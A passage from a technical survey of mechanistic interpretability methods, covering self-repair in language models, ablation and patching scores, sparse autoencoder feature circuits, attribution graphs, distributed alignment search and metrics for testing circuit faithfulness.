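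They tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, but the labelling method makes that result almost certain. The OR connections into a component almost all came from parts with the same function in Wang and colleagues' circuit, while the AND connections usually came from parts with different functions. The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the two searches match. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, it will keep some ADDER connections that the other drops, and the method will mislabel them.

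### Self-repair in language models

Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy while checking whether their IOI circuit was complete. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now wrote the correct name to the output, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". Before the knockout, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names, and two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

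Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. In their version of the experiment, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the backups' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

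Larger models also compensate for ablated components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and recompute everything after it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

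"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives two reasons why ablating an attention layer can lower the top answer's logit less than expected. First, a later attention layer often contributed more after the ablation, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Second, late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit.

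Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required for it, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

### Where the repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text and defined

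self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, ablating it should lower that logit by 0.5 if nothing else changes. If the logit drops by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair appeared in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens the later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

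Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers this number to S′ and so enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. The same 2% would add only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3, which is another reason to prefer logit differences. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They also describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and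 advise treating it as a rough indication. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the IOI backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effect, so most of that growth does not depend on rescaling.

Another part comes from neurons that partly undo what earlier components wrote. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this repair. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons vary between prompts, so there is no fixed list of "repair neurons" to ablate along with the head.

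The word "backup" suggests a purpose that these mechanisms may not have. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers also copy names in more general text. They speculate that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head would remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. They also note that heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to be repaired, which is evidence against this as a general account.

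### Interactions in the IOI circuit

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured interactions among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using counterfactuals with three unrelated names. Restoring one of the name movers in the counterfactual run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Patching the same head in the normal run lowers it by only 0.294, which ranks 12th. But denoising gives scores close to zero to heads that help detect the repeated name, because they contribute only when other heads are also processing the original prompt.

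Groups of heads also interact. Patching the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the other 118 lowers it by 1.44. These add up to 6.19, but patching all 144 heads lowers the difference by only 3.68, which is less than patching the circuit alone. The other 118 heads therefore raise the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's when the circuit is intact, but lower it when the circuit is patched.

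The measurements also suggest that some of the backups seem to contribute to the task even when the name movers are working. For three of the four backups that resemble name movers, patching has nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. Other backups do change. The effect of one rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are knocked out, and the effect of another goes from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (0.24). Wang and colleagues picked the eight backups by their direct influence after the knockout, so a head could be included even if its influence hadn't increased.

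### Testing again after a removal

If a researcher already knows the main components, the simplest remedy is to remove them and then score everything else again. Gong and colleagues do this with a method they call conditional co-ablation:

score = size of the component's effect with the main set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

When C is the main set in the four-unit network, C′ has an effect of 0 before C is removed and 1.2 afterwards, so it scores 1.2. A and B both score 0, A because it has no effect in either case and B because its effect is the same in both. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact model cannot always replace the test after removal, because a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing.

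With the three name movers as the main set, the score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed. Each candidate takes only two extra measurements. The evidence is weaker outside IOI, where the rank correlation between the score and the measured repair averaged 0.12 over 12 tests. The method also needs a main set to start from, and ordinary patching may rank the main components too low to identify them.

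### Averaging over every subset

Shapley values, which come from game theory, do not require a main set. They divide the value of a team's work among its members. For a network, let V(S) be its performance when only the components in S work. The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = average of V(S with i added) − V(S)

where the average runs over all possible orders of adding the components, and S contains those that come before i.

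In the four-unit network, V is the mean output. Adding A never changes it, so A gets 0. Adding B always raises it by 0.5, so B gets 0.5. Adding C raises it by 1.2 if C′ has not been added yet and by 0 otherwise. C comes before C′ in 12 of the 24 orders, so C gets 0.6, and by symmetry so does C′. The values add up to the full output, since 0 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.7.

C now outranks B, the reverse of their order under single removals. The values also don't distinguish redundant units from units that only work together. In an AND pair worth 1.2, whichever unit is added second contributes the whole 1.2, so each unit again gets 0.6. Each unit's credit also shrinks as the number of redundant units grows. With twelve interchangeable copies of C, each would get 0.1, and a researcher with a cutoff of 0.2 would discard them all.

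Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets of n components, which is infeasible for real models. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimate the values by sampling random orders. For each order, they start from the full network, remove units one by one, and stop once performance has collapsed. They also stop sampling units that are clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a small image classifier, this second shortcut reduced the number of samples for most units from on the order of 100,000 to under 10,000.

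One study scored 17,216 filters (the neurons of an image network) in the classifier Inception-v3. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The scores thus identify filters that the network badly needs, but they may still miss backups, such as an OR pair, where the network needs only one of two filters. If a network collapses once a random tenth of its filters is gone, both filters of the pair will be missing before the collapse in only about 1% of removal orders, so the pair gets almost no credit even when the scores are calculated exactly.

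### Holding later components fixed

McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the layers that would compensate if that layer were removed. They suggested looking for an answer in the literature on actual causality. In a standard example from that literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, but her throw is still what broke it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

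In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this idea to circuits. They patch a set of components M while pinning some later components W, called witnesses, to their values from the original run:

pinned effect = Y(orig, M orig, W orig) − Y(orig, M cf, W orig)

Here Y is the logit difference, "orig" and "cf" mark values from the original and counterfactual prompts, and everything outside M and W is recomputed as usual. Researchers rarely know which witnesses to pin, so the witness-integrated set effect (WISE) averages this quantity over random choices of M and W. WISE also has a denoising version.

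On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the backup name movers score higher than the primary ones without witnesses (0.74 against 0.14), but lower with witnesses (0.60 against 1.16). The backups' score of 0.74 is another sign that they are not simply dormant in the intact model.

Pinning deals with only one kind of redundancy. Suppose P normally fires, Q fires only when P is silent, and the output is 2·(P + Q). Compare this with C and C′ on an input where both fire and contribute 2:

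| Unit | Removed alone | Removed after its partner | Shapley value | Removed with later units pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C′ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| P (primary) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Q (dormant backup) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Pinning is the only method that distinguishes P from Q. It does not detect C and C′, because C′ is already active and does not respond to C. To detect that pair, a researcher has to patch both units together, which is why WISE scores sets of units.

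### Learning which sets to patch

Averaging over enough sets takes too many runs in a large model, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a search called JuntaLearner. Each component has a score that starts at 0, and a training step goes as follows:

1. Add random noise to every score and select the k components with the highest totals. Repeat this to get several sets.
2. For each set, pin a chosen share of the later components, which can be none, half or all of them.
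3. Patch each set on the same prompt pairs and measure the pinned effect.
4. Use gradients through a smoothed version of the selection to raise the scores of components that make the effect larger.

The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 in GPT-2 small, so the search can first find components that matter jointly and then separate them. The final ranking adds up each component's gradients over the whole run, because the training algorithm rescales its updates, which keeps the scores from reflecting how large the effects were.

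The number of runs does not grow with the number of components. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head exactly. On the two smaller models, training was slower than exact patching.

In all three models, shrinking the sets gave better rankings than training on single components throughout. But with one standard configuration per model, JuntaLearner did only slightly better overall than exact patching of single heads. On "kill", which measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is removed, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 and exact patching averaged 0.64.

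### Pinning and states that never occur

A pinned run puts the network in a state that perhaps no input would produce. The name movers have lost their information, but the later heads still give the outputs they would give if the name movers were intact. Rushing and Nanda warn that ordinary ablation also creates unnatural states. Pinning makes the state less natural still, because it suppresses the network's own response to the ablation.

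Pinning can also block the effect a researcher wants to measure. If the name movers are pinned, patching the earlier heads that influence their attention cannot change the name movers' output, so those earlier heads score lower. If every later component is pinned, patching a component measures only its direct effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that pinning all eligible heads made the circuits worse on all three of their measures in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved only "net", the measure that subtracts damage to other tasks. Their standard configurations pin nothing. Their tests also leave every component outside the patched set free to respond, so a ranking does not score higher for describing the pinned network. This may help to explain why pinning did not improve the circuits in most of the experiments.

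The right score therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. Pinning shows which heads produced "Mary" in the normal run, and the IOI result answers that question well. Pinning is the wrong measurement for a researcher who wants to stop the model from producing "Mary", because the backups will then be free to respond. That researcher needs to patch the name movers and the backups together and let the rest of the network respond.

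## Do learned features show what the network uses?

Most of the measurements so far concern heads and neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, so ablating one can show that the model depends on it, but not which of its functions matters. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hoping to separate these functions into individual features. But SAEs are trained only to reconstruct the network's activations accurately using few active features, so training does not test whether the network uses those features.

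### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE features as the components of circuits. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They then searched for circuits as follows:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and a counterfactual one, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
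2. Write each activation vector as x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε, where f is a feature's activation, v is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the SAE's error.
3. Treat each feature and each error term, at each token position, as a component. Estimate the effect of patching it using integrated gradients with ten steps.
4. Average the effects over many prompt pairs and keep the components above a cutoff. Do the same for the connections between them.

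The sum in step 2 is exact because it includes the error, so rewriting the activations this way doesn't change the model's output. But the error can hold information that the features should capture. In the earlier example with red and green together, the error was half the vector, so ablating both colour features would leave half the signal. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

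On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 components recovered most of the model's preference for the correct verb, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to recover half. The comparison favours features in two ways. First, the "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of attention and MLP layers, not the values between an MLP layer's two matrices. Second, each error term counts as one component although it is a vector of 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues agree that error terms can't be compared fairly with neurons, and removing the residual-stream error terms severely damaged the circuits.

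This objection applies less to their completeness test. Ablating a few components of the circuit removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error term left in place. When they ablated neurons instead, it took hundreds to produce the same effect.

Circuits small enough for people to read are much less faithful. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the cutoff until 86 components remained. Some of the features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, some detect the start of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, and others promote singular or plural verbs. This is a plausible account of how the model does the task, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

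They also tried to make a classifier rely less on gender while still relying on profession. The classifier had learned to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. A human judge then picked out the features in its circuit that were unrelated to profession, and the researchers ablated them. The answers now matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.0%, where 50% would be chance. Ablating neurons instead of features gave 75.5% for profession and 73.2% for gender. This is good evidence that the ablated features were fairly specific to gender. Few of the experiments in earlier sections tested for such specificity.

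### Graphs from a replacement model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the MLP layers, instead of SAEs. They built a replacement model by swapping every MLP output for the transcoder's reconstruction and leaving attention unchanged. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model, which had 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Agreement would probably be higher on easier text, because they tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, but a model that often predicts a different token is still a poor substitute for the original.

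To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model in two ways. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and token position, and they fix the attention weights and normalisation at their values in the original run. These corrections guarantee that the model's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but the outputs can differ after an intervention because the added errors stay fixed. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 3, so the added error is 2. If an intervention changes the input so that the real layer would output 8 and the transcoder outputs 4, adding the same error gives 6 instead of 8.

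An attribution graph describes this corrected model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the possible output tokens. Its connections have the strength

connection from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

where the weight is constant for a given prompt. The connections into a feature add up to its input, apart from constant terms. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph cannot explain how the information in them arose. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

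For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the sum. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues went back to the original model and set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

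These interventions support the main paths in the graph, but they could not reveal every mistake. The researchers kept the attention weights fixed both in the graph and during the interventions, so neither covers effects that work by changing where the model attends. In one of their examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly through attention. In the tests on this prompt, they also intervened on the layers that produced the largest effect on the output. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a group of features can matter, but it exaggerates how much the group typically matters.

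In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the method on many other tasks. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between the features for Dallas and those for Austin.

### One concept, several features

A larger SAE often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting can make an important concept look unimportant. Suppose ablating a feature lowers the logit difference by 0.6 on average, and a larger SAE splits it into six features that each fire on a sixth of the prompts. Each of the six then has an average effect of 0.1 across all prompts. With a cutoff of 0.2, a researcher would keep the original feature but discard all six narrower ones.

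Similarly, three features in the acronym graph fired on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts, although only the word's first letter mattered for the task. Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three together. No automatic method they tried could do all the grouping they needed, so the components in their simplified diagrams depend partly on human judgement.

Feature absorption is a less obvious problem. Chanin and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption*, where they looked for features that track a word's first letter. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on some words that start with S, such as "short". A feature for the word itself activated instead and carried the information about the first letter.

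The sparsity penalty encourages this. In a simplified case, let other words starting with S have the activation vector (1, 0), and let "short" have (1, 1), where the second number is whatever distinguishes "short" from them. Two dictionaries of unit-length directions can reconstruct both vectors perfectly:

| Feature directions | Activations on other S words | Activations on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
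|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training selects the second dictionary because its penalty is lower. Its "starts with S" feature is 0 on "short", so ablating that feature there has no effect, even if the model uses the first letter of "short" just as it does for other words. Ablating the feature for "short" removes both the first-letter information and the information specific to that word, which the dictionary was supposed to separate.

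Features also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. On an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only about 30% of them between runs.

SAEs trained from different starting points can share a good deal of structure but divide it into features differently. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M from several starting points, computed an attribution graph for each run and tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's. Pairing each feature with at most one counterpart recovered 22% of the graph, measured by squared connection strength. Writing each feature as a combination of several features recovered 57%. Only 20% of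 the feature directions could be matched by a single direction from the other run. A list of the features a model uses for a task therefore depends partly on which SAE the researcher trained.

### Clear labels and causal effects

Researchers usually label features by giving a language model the texts on which a feature fires and asking for a description. Ronge and colleagues point out that these labels are independent of how the features influence the network's behaviour. A correct label therefore doesn't show whether the network uses the feature.

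In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random parameters. The features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models, probably because a random network still passes on information about its input. A feature can respond specifically to a word in the text even if the network hasn't learned to do anything with that word.

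Interpretable features are also not reliably the best for controlling a trained model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and gave each SAE two scores. The interpretability score measures how well a language model, given a description of a feature, can predict which texts activate it. For the steering score, they amplified features while the model wrote, and a language model judged whether the text contained the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.30. If there are no ties, the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and not clearly different from zero for the least sparse ones.

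The features that respond to a concept are often not those that make the model produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad et al., 2025) scored the two properties separately and found that features rarely score high on both. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. Wang, Hu and colleagues chose the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by another 53% on average, and the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

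Successful steering is not good evidence that the model normally uses a feature, because steering usually sets the feature to values it would rarely or never take otherwise. Steering is also unreliable. Ronge and colleagues found that its results in Llama 3.1 8B were sensitive to the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context.

Ablating a feature comes closer to testing whether the network uses it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond to just one word and its variants, because it is clear what such a feature should affect. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in its word's logit. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, this lowered the logit significantly more than ablating other features with similar activation did.

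The effects were mostly small. About half of the features were for content nouns, and ablating one of these lowered its word's logit by an average of 0.06. Only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Ablating a feature for a number had a much larger effect, lowering the logit by an average of 0.52. So "causally necessary" here means that a feature has a detectable effect, though the model may still be able to produce the word without it.

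The results also depend on the SAE. Cho and colleagues tested two families of SAE on Gemma-3-1B. The effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one family and in 18 of 25 with the other. They report an even larger contrast with a third family, LlamaScope, whose features the model seemed able to replace almost immediately. But they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other two only on Gemma models, so the difference could come from the models. The Gemma-3-1B comparison avoids this problem because it uses one model, and it is enough to show that if "the feature for this word" is necessary with one SAE, it won't necessarily be with another.

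Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attribution scores identify the SAE features that affect a language model's output. They trained small classifiers to recognise positive and negative film reviews from the SAE features of GPT-2 small, and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and activation times gradient. For a classifier with one hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They then changed individual features in the language model and measured how much this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The scores correlated with the size of these effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and did not predict their direction.

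Xie and Al-Moubayed reasonably conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they are right. But their scores explain the output of the probing classifier, while their interventions measure the output of the language model, which may rely on different features. Guo and colleagues took gradients of the language model's own output and correctly predicted the direction of most ablation effects. The poor results may therefore be due less to attribution than to using a probe as a substitute for the model.

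### Features that enter and leave

Many SAEs use a TopK rule, which keeps the k features with the highest scores at each token and sets the rest to zero. This can make attribution graphs misleading. Suppose k = 2 and three features have scores of 3, 1.00 and 0.99. The SAE keeps the first two, so the feature activations are (3, 1.00, 0). An intervention in an earlier layer then lowers the second score by 0.02. The activations become (3, 0, 0.99), but an ordinary attribution graph includes only the features that were active before the intervention, so it predicts (3, 0.98, 0).

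Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers and found that zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the change in the activations. Li therefore proposed adding the predicted change to every feature's score and applying the TopK rule again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted change from 74% of the true change to 12%.

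The improved method predicted the features more accurately than the ordinary graph but, surprisingly, predicted the output less accurately. Li put each method's predicted activations back into the model and compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb with the true change. The average error was 0.285 logits for the improved method and 0.146 for the ordinary graph. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

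The SAE's error term explains this. In the example, the intervention hardly changes the activation vector, but the SAE replaces one feature with another, so its reconstruction changes a lot. Since the vector is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, the error must change by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction. Li's test kept the old error, so it added a large change that does not occur in the model. A feature that switches on after an intervention may therefore reflect only how the SAE represents the vector. Rerunning the model after the intervention shows what the model does, and in Li's tests on a graphics processor, this was also faster than the improved prediction.

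The problem is much smaller for SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score, like those of Marks and colleagues. In these SAEs, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, each feature has its own threshold. Features can jump at these thresholds too, but Li did not measure how often.

### Searching for a known variable

SAEs find features without a researcher specifying what to look for. A researcher who already has a hypothesis about how the model does a task can instead search for directions that fit it. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed.

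The hypothesis is a simple algorithm with named variables. For addition, it could be the method taught in school, with a variable for the carried 1. In 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Running the algorithm on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 gives 32. If the network stores the carry in some part of its activations, replacing that part with its value from 30 + 47 should make the network answer 32 too.

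DAS looks for this part with a version of the patching formula for a single direction. It uses several perpendicular directions of length 1:

patched = b + (v₁·a − v₁·b) v₁ + (v₂·a − v₂·b) v₂ + …

Here b is the activation vector on 17 + 25 and a is the one on 30 + 47. The directions start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them over many pairs of inputs so that the patched network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible. The score is the share of new pairs on which the patched network and the algorithm give the same answer.

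Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with other methods in one part of their MIB benchmark. For SAE features, they learned a mask that selects which features to swap. They did the same for "neurons", which here are the plain coordinates of the residual stream. As a baseline, they swapped the full vector. The table gives the percentage of matching answers in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers:

| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | SAE features | Full vector |
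|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer in a science question | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Letter of the correct answer | 88 | 82 | 70 | 63 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

SAE features did not beat plain coordinates by more than chance on any of these variables, and they did clearly worse on the science questions. This is surprising because the residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates should be close to an arbitrary choice of axes. However, the benchmark does not reward a method for using few components or ones that people can understand, which are the main reasons for training an SAE.

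DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the answers it is supposed to produce, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as a target for methods without such supervision. But this supervised search can find a direction that controls the answer by a route the network does not normally use, as in Makelov and colleagues' copying network. Testing on new pairs guards against memorising the training pairs but not against this problem. DAS also does not always score highest. At the best single layer, it controlled the answer letter in 94% of cases, while swapping selected coordinates did so in 99%.

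No method found the carried 1 in Gemma, and the best score in Llama-3.1-8B was 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may not represent it linearly. The first explanation would fit the addition graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model combines separate estimates of the last digit and the overall size to get the answer. Researchers can use DAS to test a hypothesis but not to find a new one if it fails, whereas SAEs and transcoders can at least help them decide where to look.

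### Back to neurons

If neurons identify what a model relies on as well as SAE features do, training SAEs for this purpose may not be worthwhile. Neurons may still be viable despite Marks and colleagues' comparison, which seemed to rule them out. Arora and colleagues shrank the neuron circuits about a hundredfold, as described earlier, just by measuring before each MLP layer's output projection.

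With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Switching to RelP closed the gap, and the roughly 200 neurons selected this way were almost perfectly complete as well as faithful. Most of the apparent advantage of features therefore came from where the researchers measured the neurons and how they scored them. Experiments on Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion. Neurons also have no error term, because they are exact parts of the model.

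To find the connections in a neuron circuit, Arora and colleagues used RelP to rank those between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. Keeping about 10% of the possible connections gave a faithfulness of over 80%.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task with two possible answers, so they also tried Lindsey and colleagues' question about Dallas. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, 257 neurons had high attribution scores. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the groups from Lindsey and colleagues' graph, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Changing five of the six groups altered the model's top answer as expected. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the sixth group, "state", did not alter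 the top answer.

Arora and colleagues chose the neurons by hand and picked a separate factor for each group, so the groups are partly based on the earlier study. They made fewer choices in a test of a single neuron, where they took the neuron with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group and changed its activation on 50 questions about different states. In most cases, this could switch the answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

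Neurons are still hard to interpret. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand. Features may also have an advantage on other tasks, since *The Knowledge Microscope* favours them for factual recall. On the evidence so far, researchers who only want to know which parts of a model a task depends on can start with neurons, but features are more useful for working out what those parts represent.

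Neither kind of unit has led to a full explanation of a large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to produce, and that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting towards safety work that could be useful sooner. The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. It already uses such tools in monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

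## Testing a set of components found in a real model

A search produces a list of components, whichever units a researcher measures. Nobody knows the correct list for a model trained on ordinary text, so researchers can only check whether a proposed list has the properties a correct one would have. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

### Faithfulness at many sizes

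The usual starting point is faithfulness, but a single score depends on where the researcher cut off the ranking. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1:

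CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit containing a share k of the network, and k runs from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. Each area is approximated by multiplying the distance between neighbouring circuit sizes by the average of the values at those sizes, then adding up the results.

Here are two invented curves that differ at only one size:

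| | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, first ranking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness, second ranking | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.34 |

For the second ranking, CPR is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.14, and CMD is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.34. The part of the curve above 1 has an area of 0.24, which adds to both scores. This improves the ranking's result on CPR, where higher is better, but worsens it on CMD, where lower is better.

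Circuits that omit the negative name movers, for example, can overshoot in this way. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it. The choice of metric can determine which method scores better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but its average CMD was worse, at about 0.92 against 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

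Neither area depends much on small circuits, although these are usually what researchers are looking for. With Mueller and colleagues' ten sizes, the four circuits that contain 1% of the network or less have a combined weight of 1.4%, while the circuits with 20% and 50% have a combined weight of 60%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore propose a circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages the curve on a logarithmic scale:

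CRS = [w₁·min(1, h₁) + w₂·min(1, h₂) + …] / [w₁ + w₂ + …]

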